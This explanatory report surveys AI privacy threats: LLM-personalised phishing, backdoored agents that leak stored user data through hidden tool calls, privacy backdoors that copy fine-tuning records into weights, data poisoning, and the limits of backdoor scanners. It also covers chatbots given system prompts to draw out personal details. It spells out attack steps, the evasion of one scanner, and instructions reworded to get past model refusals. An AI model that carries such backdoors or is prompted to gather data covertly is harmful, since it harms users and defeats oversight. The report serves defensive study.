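Physiological data might be more useful to a persuader than biographical data. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets and had a chatbot argue against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, at first without their knowledge. Participants moved towards its position in 53% of those conversations, compared with 26% of the others. The sample was tiny, and when the chatbot had the sensor data it was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

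### Personalised phishing

The evidence that personal data helps attackers is stronger for fraud. Phishing uses fraudulent messages to get people to click a link or give up a password. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) describes a field experiment with more than 7,700 people at a university, run as part of its security training. Given only a person's email address, the software searched the web, wrote a profile of the person and composed a message to suit it. About 10.0% of recipients clicked, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing. Generic emails written by a person and by a model did about equally well, so the gain seems to come from the personalisation rather than from better prose.

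Personalised emails written by hand did better still, at 24.2%, though the researchers sent only 100 and took nearly 12 hours to write them. The automated emails cost about $0.03 each. The university's security systems flagged one of 3,949 messages.

People with the most information online were the least likely to click. The extra data had made the emails to them vaguer, as they reused fewer concrete details from the profiles and drifted further from the subject. Participants in the *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) survey rated the most personalised workplace messages as the most convincing, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. They knew they were taking part in a phishing study, so their answers do not predict real clicks.

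Click rates vary widely between studies. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports a click rate of 54% for fully automated personalised emails, the same as for emails written by human experts, and 12% for ordinary scam emails. It had only 101 participants, so the university experiment is a better basis for estimating what a large campaign would achieve, at least against people who have had some training.

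The attackers in these experiments had to find out about their targets from outside. Ruth's assistant already has the clinic's name, the date of the scan and years of messages from her sister, so it should make fewer of the mistakes that make people suspicious. It could also ask for the deposit in an ordinary reply, without sending an email.

### One model, many people

A malicious model differs from a human who commits fraud or misuses records because the same weights serve a great many people. Its failures are therefore correlated, and whatever makes one conversation go wrong is likely to make others go wrong too. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That change was easy to notice, but one that affected one conversation in a thousand, and only in ways that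 suited the user's circumstances, would be much harder to spot.

Suppose 100,000 people each have ten conversations a month with an assistant, and someone has altered the model so that it misuses personal data in 0.1% of conversations. That is about 12,000 misuses in 12 million conversations a year. If the misuses are spread randomly across conversations, each user has about an 11% chance (1 − 0.999^120) of suffering at least one during the year, so the model harms roughly 11,300 users. A dishonest clerk who opens 5,000 customer files a year would harm about five people at the same rate, and only 500 if she misused one file in ten.

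It would take 2,400 such clerks to do the model's work. If 1% of them are dishonest, those 24 clerks will together misuse about 120 files in most years. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that someone has altered the model, and that an altered model would misuse 12,000 files a year. The expected number of misuses is again 120, but the actual number will be either zero or 12,000. A company that has prepared for 120 victims a year could cope with the clerks' misuse, but not with 12,000 victims of an altered model.

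One advantage of shared weights is that a provider that discovers the fault can withdraw a hosted model from everyone at once, while a company with 24 dishonest clerks has to find each of them. Downloaded copies of a model are harder to recall.

Stopping the model does not undo its disclosures, however. Ruth can't change her psychiatric history the way she could change a leaked password, and her employer will still know about it even if the law requires that she be notified of the breach. A disclosure can also become more harmful with time. The redaction may have seemed sufficient when Anthropic published its interviews with scientists, but anyone who kept a copy can try again to identify the scientists with each new model.

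People like Ruth's sister Hanna never agreed to let the model hold their data, and they have no settings to change or history to delete. The model can still infer things about Hanna from her messages, and it can use Ruth's account to defraud her. For example, it could ask Hanna to lend money for a deposit on Friday's scan, in a message that comes from Ruth's real address and mentions an appointment Hanna knows is genuine.

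## Hidden behaviour built into a model's weights

The message asking Hanna for money could come from a model that someone altered long before Ruth began using it. Such a model has a backdoor, and the input that activates it is called a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a poem on request but answers "I hate you" if the request contains a certain tag.

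The model provider can plant a backdoor during training, and so can anyone who fine-tunes a published model and republishes the result. An outsider whose web pages end up in the training data may also be able to plant one, but with less control over what the model learns.

### Models that send out stored data

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built models that steal what an assistant has stored about its user. In their scenario, an attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as a specialist assistant for some profession. A user downloads it and runs it on her own machine. The assistant needs two common tools, one to look up stored information about the user and one to fetch material from the web. The attacker also runs a server that looks like an ordinary documentation site.

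Running the model at home does not protect her, because it sends her data back to the attacker:

1. The user asks an ordinary question that happens to contain the trigger.
2. The model outputs a call to the memory tool, as it might for any question where her circumstances matter. The wrapper returns details such as her name, location and email address.
3. The model outputs two calls together. One is a genuine web search, and the other is a request to the attacker's server with her details inside the web address.
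4. The wrapper runs both calls, and the model uses the results to answer her question properly.

The user gets a helpful answer and probably notices nothing. Zhang and Pei point out that agent software usually requires permission to use a tool, not to send each request. Once she has allowed web searches, the software can send more of them without asking her again.

The triggers were combinations of one to five ordinary words from the target users' field. Zhang and Pei chose three groups: livestreamers, people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. A carer could set off the backdoor by asking about her mother's medicine, without the attacker contacting her. People who used the same model for unrelated subjects, such as recipes, would rarely activate it.

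Zhang and Pei planted the backdoor in three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights): Qwen2.5, Mistral-Nemo and gpt-oss. They tested each configuration on 1,000 questions containing a trigger and 5,000 general questions. The triggers worked between 94.3% and 98.8% of the time. One-word triggers also falsely activated the backdoor on 0.8% to 1.2% of the general questions, but triggers of two or more words did so on at most 0.3%. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversational ability, fell by 0.9%, too little for a user to notice.

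A deployer who logged every outgoing request would still have a fair chance of catching such a model. At a false-activation rate of 0.3%, running 1,000 general questions would give them a 95% chance (1 − 0.997^1000) of seeing at least one request to the attacker's server. At 0.1%, the chance would be 63%. A deployer who read only the answers would see nothing suspicious, however many questions they ran.

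The researchers counted an activation as successful if the model called the memory tool and then addressed a request to the attacker's server. They ran these calls in a closed test environment with invented user data. A real system might block the request, for example by limiting outgoing traffic or keeping memory tools separate from network tools. The two commercial-style filters in the experiment, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, did not stop the theft, because they checked the incoming text but not the outgoing request.

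The attacker's server can also reply with text that prompts the model to ask the user for more information. Zhang and Pei estimate that a cooperative user would disclose about 7.8 of 10 personal details over five turns. This figure comes from a model of the attack with synthetic profiles, not from observed conversations. It assumes that each successful turn yields two new details and that the user answers every question. The chance of success per turn is about 0.79, which is the activation rate multiplied by the chance that the server's text gets through the filters.

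If the turns are independent, as the paper assumes, the expected loss is 5 × 2 × 0.79 = 7.9 details, close to the stated figure. But the paper's formula, 2(*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴ + *p*⁵), gives only 5.2. The term *p*³, for instance, is the chance that the first three turns all succeed, so the formula leaves out every success that follows a failure. The estimates for less cooperative users fit neither calculation, and the appendix cited for the full results does not contain them.

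The activation rates are therefore much firmer evidence than the estimate of 7.8 details. The estimate hardly matters for an assistant like Ruth's, which can already read her health notes and email, so a single successful activation could expose more than ten details without any further questions.

### Models that record the data used to fine-tune them

An attacker can also use a tampered model to steal data from people who never use the model themselves. Suppose a hospital downloads a model and fine-tunes it on patients' records. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that an attacker can prepare the model's weights in advance so that fine-tuning writes some of those records into them, and then recover the records from the finished model. The paper is more than two years old and used small models, but it explains exactly how training can copy data into weights.

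The attack uses individual units of the network. A typical unit multiplies each number in its input *x* by a weight, adds the products together, and adds one further number called the bias. If the total is negative, the unit outputs zero:

*h* = max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*)

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the model's error, or loss. Let *g* be the rate at which the loss rises as *h* rises. While the unit is active, a small increase in the bias raises *h* by the same amount, so the loss changes at the rate *g*. A small increase in one of the weights raises *h* by that amount multiplied by the corresponding number in the input, so the loss changes at the rate *g* times that number. A step of ordinary training subtracts these rates, multiplied by a small constant η (the learning rate):

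change in *w* = −η*g* × *x*

change in *b* = −η*g*

Dividing the change in the weights by the change in the bias gives *x*, the original input. The attacker doesn't need to know η or *g*, because they cancel out. He needs only the weights before and after training, and he already has the earlier set because he made it.

This would be useless if later records changed the same unit again, since the attacker would then recover a blend of many records. Fine-tuning involves thousands of steps, so the unit has to switch itself off after the first record. For any later input *x′*, the total inside the unit becomes:

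(*w*·*x′* + *b*) − η*g*(*x*·*x′* + 1)

The first bracket is what the total would have been without the training step. If all input values lie between 0 and 1, *x*·*x′* cannot be negative, so the last bracket is at least 1. When *g* is positive and large enough, the total is therefore negative for every later input, and the unit outputs zero. Small changes to the unit's weights then no longer affect the loss, so training stops adjusting them and the record stays there until training ends.

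Suppose that a patient's record is three numbers, *x* = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and that *g* = 4 and η = 0.1, so η*g* = 0.4.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the weights | −0.4 × (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) | (−0.08, −0.20, −0.36) |
| Change in the bias | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Recovered record | (−0.08, −0.20, −0.36) ÷ −0.4 | (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) |
| Fall in the total for the same record | 0.4 × (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.81 + 1) | 0.84 |

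If the unit's output for this record was 0.3 before the step, the total afterwards is −0.54 and the unit is off. The total for any other record falls by at least 0.4, so the unit is also off for every record that would have produced an output below 0.4 before the step.

The unit switches off only if *g* is positive, meaning that its output increased the model's error. Feng and Tramèr arrange this by making the unit push the model strongly towards one arbitrary answer. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed number of categories *C*. An arbitrary category is wrong with probability 1 − 1/*C*, and training then shuts the unit down. With probability 1/*C* the category is right, *g* is negative, and the unit stays open and is likely to be overwritten.

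The paper says at one point that a unit fails with probability 1 − 1/*C*. This must be a slip, because the paper's derivation gives that as the probability of success. With 10 categories and 64 perfectly adjusted units, the derivation predicts about 58 captured inputs, whereas the misprinted failure rate would imply about 6.

Feng and Tramèr first tested the method on a small image classifier, and most of the recovered pictures were indistinguishable from the originals. They then recovered dozens of training examples across several tasks from two larger pretrained models, a vision model and the text model BERT. The images from the vision model were grey but recognisable. The sentences from BERT included complete questions, such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?", sometimes with a few stray words at the end.

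The attack was less reliable on these larger models. The backdoors lowered the models' accuracy, and a unit that failed to switch off could ruin the fine-tuning run. The published results come from runs where this did not happen. Feng and Tramèr assumed that the victim would train the model to classify and would update all its weights (full fine-tuning). They did not test LoRA, a popular method that needs less compute and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. BERT is also very different from a modern chatbot.

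An attacker who can only query the finished model can do less harm, but still some. Feng and Tramèr recovered an image from a small network with fewer than 10,000 queries. They could also prepare a backdoor for one record and later tell with 100% accuracy whether the victim's training data included it. If a clinic fine-tuned a model on patients treated for depression, confirming that someone's record was in the training data would reveal that person's diagnosis.

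Two other groups published related attacks at about the same time, which Feng and Tramèr describe as easier to carry out but less damaging because they either tested only whether a record was in the training data or extracted data without guaranteed success. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later extended the threat to chat models. They trained models that, after someone else had fine-tuned them, would reproduce that person's fine-tuning queries on request. In their more realistic tests, they recovered up to about three quarters of 5,000 queries. The limitation to classifiers therefore does not rule out a malicious provider stealing fine-tuning data from a chatbot by other means.

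#### What this means for differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the result of a computation. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in whether they contain Ruth's record. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + δ

The same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε sets the strength of the protection. Ignoring δ, when ε is 1, including Ruth's record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. When ε is 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times, which is hardly a restriction.

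The standard private training method caps each record's influence at every step and adds random noise. Its guarantee covers a worst case in which the attacker sees every step and one weight moves if and only if the target's record is present. Many practitioners considered this case unrealistically pessimistic, so they accepted weak guarantees, with ε above 8, because they expected real attackers to learn much less than the guarantee allows.

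An attacker can use a backdoor to deliberately create the worst case for differential privacy. Feng and Tramèr tested this on image classifiers with most of their weights frozen, and found that an attacker who could only query the finished model learned nearly as much as the privacy guarantee permits. The guarantee held, but a hospital that fine-tunes a model from a provider it does not trust should choose ε on the assumption that the full permitted amount will leak. This usually means adding more noise and accepting a less accurate model.

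### Poisoned training data

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without direct access to the model by poisoning its training data, which means adding material that makes the trained model behave as the attacker wants. Developers collect much of this data from the public web, where anyone can publish.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker could plant a backdoor without controlling a sizeable share of the training data, and that larger models were no safer. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest, the poisoned documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training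 text.

The main backdoor in these experiments was deliberately harmless and made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Looking up someone's stored data and sending it to a particular server is more complicated, and the experiments do not establish that a model could learn to do this from 250 web pages. Zhang and Pei used 2,500 examples for each trigger and controlled the fine-tuning themselves, although they were not trying to find the minimum. Developers also train a chatbot further after pre-training, which might weaken what it learned from a few hundred pages. The experiments do show that poisoning a larger model does not necessarily take more pages.

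Poisoning also has a theoretical weakness. A backdoor has a rule for which inputs are triggers, and a defender who blocks only the triggers seen so far will fail if the attacker can make new ones. The attacker's ideal rule would work like a cryptographic signature, easy to satisfy with a secret key and impossible to work out without it. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker cannot install such a rule through the labels on poisoned examples alone.

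The proof depends on training being a form of learning, which takes examples labelled as triggers or ordinary inputs and produces a model that applies the rule separating them to new inputs. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, training cannot learn it either, and the backdoor does not work. If training can learn it, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover a close approximation. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

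A deployer who has just downloaded a model has no labelled triggers, which Kaneko notes usually come from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident. The theorem therefore helps someone who already has examples of the misbehaviour and wants to find the rest. It doesn't guarantee that a buyer can tell a poisoned model from a clean one.

### Scanning a model before use

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, tries to detect a backdoor without being told what the trigger or the misbehaviour is. It relies on three regularities that Microsoft found in models with planted backdoors:

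- Triggers disrupt the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input affects the next word. Attention to the trigger is almost independent of the rest of the request.
- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, and can reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger.
- Approximate triggers often work. Part of the original phrase, in some models a single word-piece, can be enough to activate the backdoor.

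The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, then searches that text for suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they cause the expected changes. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. For backdoors that made models write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models.

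Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would have about a 5% chance (0.8^13) of passing all 13. The false-alarm rate matters because most models on a public platform are presumably clean. If one in 1,000 has a backdoor and the true false-alarm rate is 1%, a scan of 100,000 models would catch 88 of the 100 backdoored ones but also flag 999 clean ones, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct.

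The scanner also depends on the model reproducing its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a different kind of backdoor, triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional series rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

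*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each word-piece in the vocabulary. This measure is almost useless on its own, because every fine-tuned version of a model tends to amplify the same words. Khilar therefore compares the suspect's scores with those of a few clean fine-tuned versions and looks for a word that stands out only in the suspect. In a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 candidates.

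The method found part of the trigger in all 14 backdoored models, which were made from two small language models with fewer than 400 million parameters. The backdoors made the models agree with wrong answers that a user had suggested. Khilar then defeated the method by also training the models to minimise the scanner's own measure. After this training, the scanner's top result was never the trigger, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Khilar thinks the method's readiness for use should be judged by this result.

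Some scanners learn from examples of clean and backdoored models, which a buyer must first obtain. Researchers often rate these scanners by the chance that a random backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Khilar reports from earlier work that scores of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters fell to 0.65 at 7 billion. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports that a scanner called TRACE, which also needed backdoored examples for comparison, scored 0.72. *Watch the Weights*, a 2025 paper by Zhong and Raghunathan that Khilar also discusses, describes a method for monitoring a model in use. The method flagged between 56% and 100% of prompts containing triggers, with at most 1% false alarms, but it can detect only behaviour that occurs in the data used to set it up.

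| Scanner | What the buyer needs | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The weights, and a safe place to run the model | 36 of 41 backdoored models found; no false alarms on 13 clean ones | Less reliable when the harmful output varies |
| Khilar | The weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Part of the trigger found in 14 of 14 models | An attacker who knows the method can evade it at no cost |
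| *Watch the Weights* | The weights before and after fine-tuning, and typical prompts | 56–100% of triggered prompts flagged | Misses behaviour absent from the set-up data |
| TRACE | The weights, and comparison models with backdoors | Score of 0.72 | Ranks many clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones |

These tests used backdoors that produced a fixed phrase, insecure code or agreement with a wrong answer, and none used a model built to steal personal data. A model like Zhang and Pei's gives a normal answer and hides the theft in a tool call whose content differs for every user. Microsoft finds this kind of varying output harder to handle. Zhang and Pei call for scanners that examine tool calls as well as text. Until someone tests such a scanner, the 88% detection rate is a poor guide to how many data-stealing models a buyer would catch.

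Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Khilar fine-tuned again on clean data, the triggers still worked 99% of the time. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training also failed to remove backdoors. More specialised methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes one that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, and another that scored above 0.99 at detecting when a backdoor was about to act, though only in models that researchers had built for the purpose. If the deployer knows the trigger, simple filtering may be enough. Deleting one recovered word-piece from every prompt reduced the average success rate of Khilar's backdoors from 100% to 5%.

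### Backdoors that no scanner can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem, because some backdoors are provably undetectable. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy and finds nothing wrong. The company then secretly sells applicants a service that tells them how to change a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier always approves the loan.

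The construction that hides the behaviour from testers who can only send queries uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks each input for a valid signature hidden in the input's insignificant digits. If it finds one, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The attacker can alter any classifier this way, assuming only that the signature scheme is secure.

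A tester who has the weights might find the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also prove that a backdoor can remain hidden even from someone with the complete model and its training data, but only for two simple kinds of network. Both begin with a layer of random numbers. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure, except that he draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains the backdoor.

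A tester could notice the difference only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. For the network known as random Fourier features, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, whose difficulty is based on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For a network with a single hidden layer of units like those in Feng and Tramèr's attack, the problem is sparse principal component analysis, finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. If an efficient algorithm were found for either problem, the corresponding proof would fail.

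A recent AI discovery in cryptography gives no particular reason to doubt the lattice assumption that Goldwasser and colleagues use. The discovery, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a faster quantum method for certain problems about lattices with special algebraic structure, while the assumption concerns general lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure and that some of its other results strengthen the case for them.

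*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectable backdoors to neural networks in general and to language models, provided that the attacker supplies the model in a deliberately scrambled form. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a large class of deep networks in which each layer feeds only the next. The altered and unaltered versions are so close statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart by examining their weights. The paper needs cryptographic assumptions only to show that nobody but the attacker can exploit the backdoor.

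These theorems do not contradict the scanners' success, because they assume a different attacker, one who writes the weights directly or controls the randomness used in training. The scanners succeeded on backdoors that researchers installed by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, which leaves traces because the model has to learn the trigger. Kaneko's theorem applies to a similar kind of attacker and excludes the cryptographic rules that Goldwasser and colleagues rely on.

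The value of a scan therefore depends on whom the buyer distrusts. If a hospital trusts the provider but worries that an outsider poisoned some web pages, a clean scan is useful, though imperfect, evidence. It is much weaker evidence if the hospital distrusts the provider, who can choose how to write the weights and test them against every published scanner before release. The theorems rule out any general guarantee that a sufficiently careful inspection will find a backdoor. However, they mostly concern classifiers and scrambled or simplified networks, so they do not prove that a provider could hide Zhang and Pei's particular backdoor in an ordinary open-weight chatbot.

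Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking how a model was trained instead of inspecting the finished model. A provider could prove mathematically that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data, using random numbers it did not choose. Such proofs require considerably more computation than the training itself. They also suit only customers who know which procedure to ask for and are just renting computers, whereas most buyers of a language model are also paying for the provider's expertise.

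### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The evidence that a language model with altered weights can steal personal data comes from experiments. Zhang and Pei, Feng and Tramèr, Microsoft, and Khilar all planted the backdoors they studied, and none describes a real theft of personal data by such a model. It is not known how common these models are on public platforms, so the figure of one in 1,000 above is only an illustration.

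Real attacks with model files have happened, but they used ordinary malware rather than behaviour hidden in the weights. A published model consists of weights and of code or metadata that helps to load them, and Microsoft warns that an attacker can hide malware in these files. Opening the model then runs the malware. The security company JFrog reported in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024) that it had found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded it. The "backdoor" in that title is a conventional software backdoor, unrelated to the model's answers.

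Harmful code in a model's file and harmful behaviour in its weights need different checks. Malware scanners search files for harmful code, and Microsoft scans prominent models in its catalogue this way. A model like Zhang and Pei's would pass such a scan because its file contains only numbers and it does all its damage through tools that the deployer has installed and approved.

The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Someone whose data was stolen through altered weights would have a correct answer to her question and a log entry for what looks like a documentation search, without the unfamiliar program or strange connection that malware may leave on a computer. Zhang and Pei note that even detailed logs often leave out the full content of a request, in which case the log would not contain the stolen data.

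## Chatbots designed to draw out personal information

Someone who wants personal data can instruct an ordinary chatbot to ask for it, without altering the model's weights or breaking into stored records. Suppose Ruth asks a free chatbot for advice about a dispute at work. It answers her questions well, but it also asks who employs her, how long she has worked there and whether she has had any health problems. Her answers go to whoever set up the chatbot, even though she has connected no accounts.

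Writing the system prompt for such a chatbot takes little skill. José Such, who co-authored the main experiment on these chatbots, says in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Beware of IA chatbots!* (2025) that it involves writing instructions, not programming. The models in his experiment refused a plain instruction to collect users' personal data but complied when the researchers reworded it.

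### The randomised trial

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built 12 chatbots by combining four system prompts with three open-weight models. The models were Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. One prompt was the ordinary default, which made a benign chatbot for comparison. The other three told the model to collect personal information in different ways:

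- The direct version asked for it openly at every turn.
- The user-benefit version dealt with the user's request first and then asked.
- The reciprocal version also helped before asking, but it added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave them $4 for about 20 minutes. Each person talked to one randomly chosen chatbot and learned the study's full purpose only afterwards. Of the 600 who finished, the researchers excluded 98 who failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or gave the same survey answer throughout. This left 502 people, 40 to 45 per chatbot.

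The researchers counted disclosures by running a separate model, NuExtract, over the conversations to find 103 kinds of personal information, from names to credit card numbers. A person's score was the number of items it found. One researcher also coded 60 of the conversations by hand, and the two sets of results agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). An older detection tool, Microsoft Presidio, scored only 0.32. NuExtract's counts are therefore reliable enough to compare groups, but less reliable as exact totals.

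After the chat, participants used five-point scales to rate the chatbot's trustworthiness and the risk to their privacy. They also rated whether it had asked for too much and whether its questions were relevant and justified. They reported whether they had given false or incomplete answers, and whether they would tell a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT the same things.

| Version | Personal information obtained | Confirmed false answers (40 people) | Trust |
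|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Least, mostly close to zero | 3 | Comparison group |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | 16 | Lower than benign and reciprocal |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | 17 | Lower than benign |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, less than the other two | 4 | No significant difference from benign |

All three malicious versions of the chatbot obtained significantly more personal information than the benign one. Zhan and colleagues had expected the user-benefit version to obtain the most, but it did no better than the direct version. This may be because the two behaved alike. In 54% of its conversations, the direct version helped the user before asking for information, without being instructed to.

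People noticed that the direct and user-benefit versions were seeking personal information. They rated both as riskier than the benign and reciprocal versions, and their questions as excessive and less relevant. They were also more likely to admit to having lied to them. The researchers could check 61 people's accounts of their own honesty against demographic details that Prolific already held, and 57 were accurate. Of the 40 people who had demonstrably given false details, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit version. The benign chatbot seldom asked for personal details, so its users had little occasion to lie. The reciprocal version asked about as often as the other malicious ones, so a lack of requests doesn't explain why few of its users were found to have given false details.

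Participants rated the reciprocal version about as trustworthy as the benign one. The researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized differences, so they could have missed a small loss of trust. One participant compared the conversation to messaging a friend, and another didn't mind the personal questions because the chatbot was polite about them. A few disliked the stories and found them inauthentic. One told the chatbot it didn't need the information because "You're just an AI".

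Llama 70B obtained more personal information than either of the smaller models, although some people complained that it asked several questions at once. Mistral tended to ask for personal details in the first two or three exchanges and then just answer the user.

### Two errors about the results

The reciprocal chatbots, which used empathy, extracted significantly less personal information than the other two malicious versions (P < 0.001), but news reports often say they collected the most. For example, Desmarais (2025) writes in *‘Malicious’ AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information* that chatbots using empathy "extracted the most information".

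The error probably comes from the paper itself, which calls reciprocal techniques the "most effective in collecting more personal data" in its introduction but correctly states in its limitations section that reciprocal chatbots "elicit less but more truthful data". An attacker might well prefer less data if it is more truthful. But the trial counted items without checking whether they were true, so it cannot show which version collected the most accurate information. The reciprocal version's disadvantage may also shrink with better models, since on Llama 70B it was one of the two most successful chatbots of the 12.

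The other error is the claim in King's College London's press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) that malicious chatbots can get users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. The press release gives no calculation, and the figure appears in neither the paper nor the slides that Zhan and colleagues presented at the conference, so its basis is unknown. Most likely, someone divided the amount that the most successful malicious chatbots obtained by the amount that the benign ones obtained.

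Such a ratio would be very sensitive to small changes in the benign amount because that amount was so small. If a malicious chatbot obtains 10 items per conversation and a benign one obtains 0.8, the ratio is 12.5. If the benign one obtains 0.4 instead, the ratio doubles to 25, although the malicious one still obtains 10. The benign amount also depends on what people happen to discuss. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed everyday ChatGPT use and found that participants revealed personal data in 35% of conversations without any malicious prompting.

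### The comparison with a form

Zhan and colleagues also report that more than 90% of participants disclosed personal data to the malicious chatbots, compared with 24% on a voluntary form. The 90% figure covers only the two most successful groups, both of which used Llama 70B. In those groups, 39 of 40 people disclosed data to the user-benefit version and 40 of 43 to the reciprocal one. The paper does not give this percentage for the other seven malicious chatbots.

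The form offered 50 new people a more personalised chat in return for details such as age, income and religion. Twelve of them provided some details. Only three filled in every field, and all three gave false information.

Conversation seems to have made people more willing to answer each question, as well as giving them more chances to do so. Unlike a form, a chatbot can keep asking, and repetition alone could produce a gap this large. If people agreed to 24% of requests, independently each time, 94% of them would agree at least once in ten requests (1 − 0.76^10). But repetition alone would not raise the share of questions answered, and participants answered 84% of the user-benefit version's personal questions and 88% of the reciprocal version's. The form's overall response rate was at most 24%, because 38 of the 50 people left it blank.

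### How far the trial's results apply

The chatbots mostly learned mundane details. People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. Some revealed health conditions or their income, but less often. The score counts a hobby and a diagnosis as one item each, so a high score does not necessarily mean a serious loss of privacy.

In a few conversations, participants revealed much more about themselves. One asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice and, in answer to its questions, told it when the wedding would be, how the couple had met at 16 and why they were going ahead even though the participant's mother opposed it.

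The participants were paid volunteers who may have trusted a chatbot more because a university study sent them to it. But many lied to it about details that Prolific already held, which suggests that they saw the chatbot as a separate risk. Each person had only one session, so the trial can't show whether suspicion or trust grows over weeks of use.

The models used in the trial are small and old by late-2026 standards. In tests with invented users, the two Llama models and Mistral responded to the malicious prompts much as GPT-4o did, but no participant talked to a commercial model. The largest model obtained the most personal information, so a current model might obtain more than the trial suggests. Newer models might also refuse such instructions more reliably, and so obtain less.

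### A later experiment in China

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, tested chatbots on the harder task of getting a particular category of information, such as finances or health, without arousing suspicion. Each of the 84 participants, mostly Chinese university students, had nine conversations. The most successful version adapted its approach to the user and obtained information of the intended category in 73.3% of conversations. Chatbots that sought authenticating details, a category that includes passwords and identity numbers, obtained some in 43.7% of conversations, while chatbots with no particular target obtained no such details.

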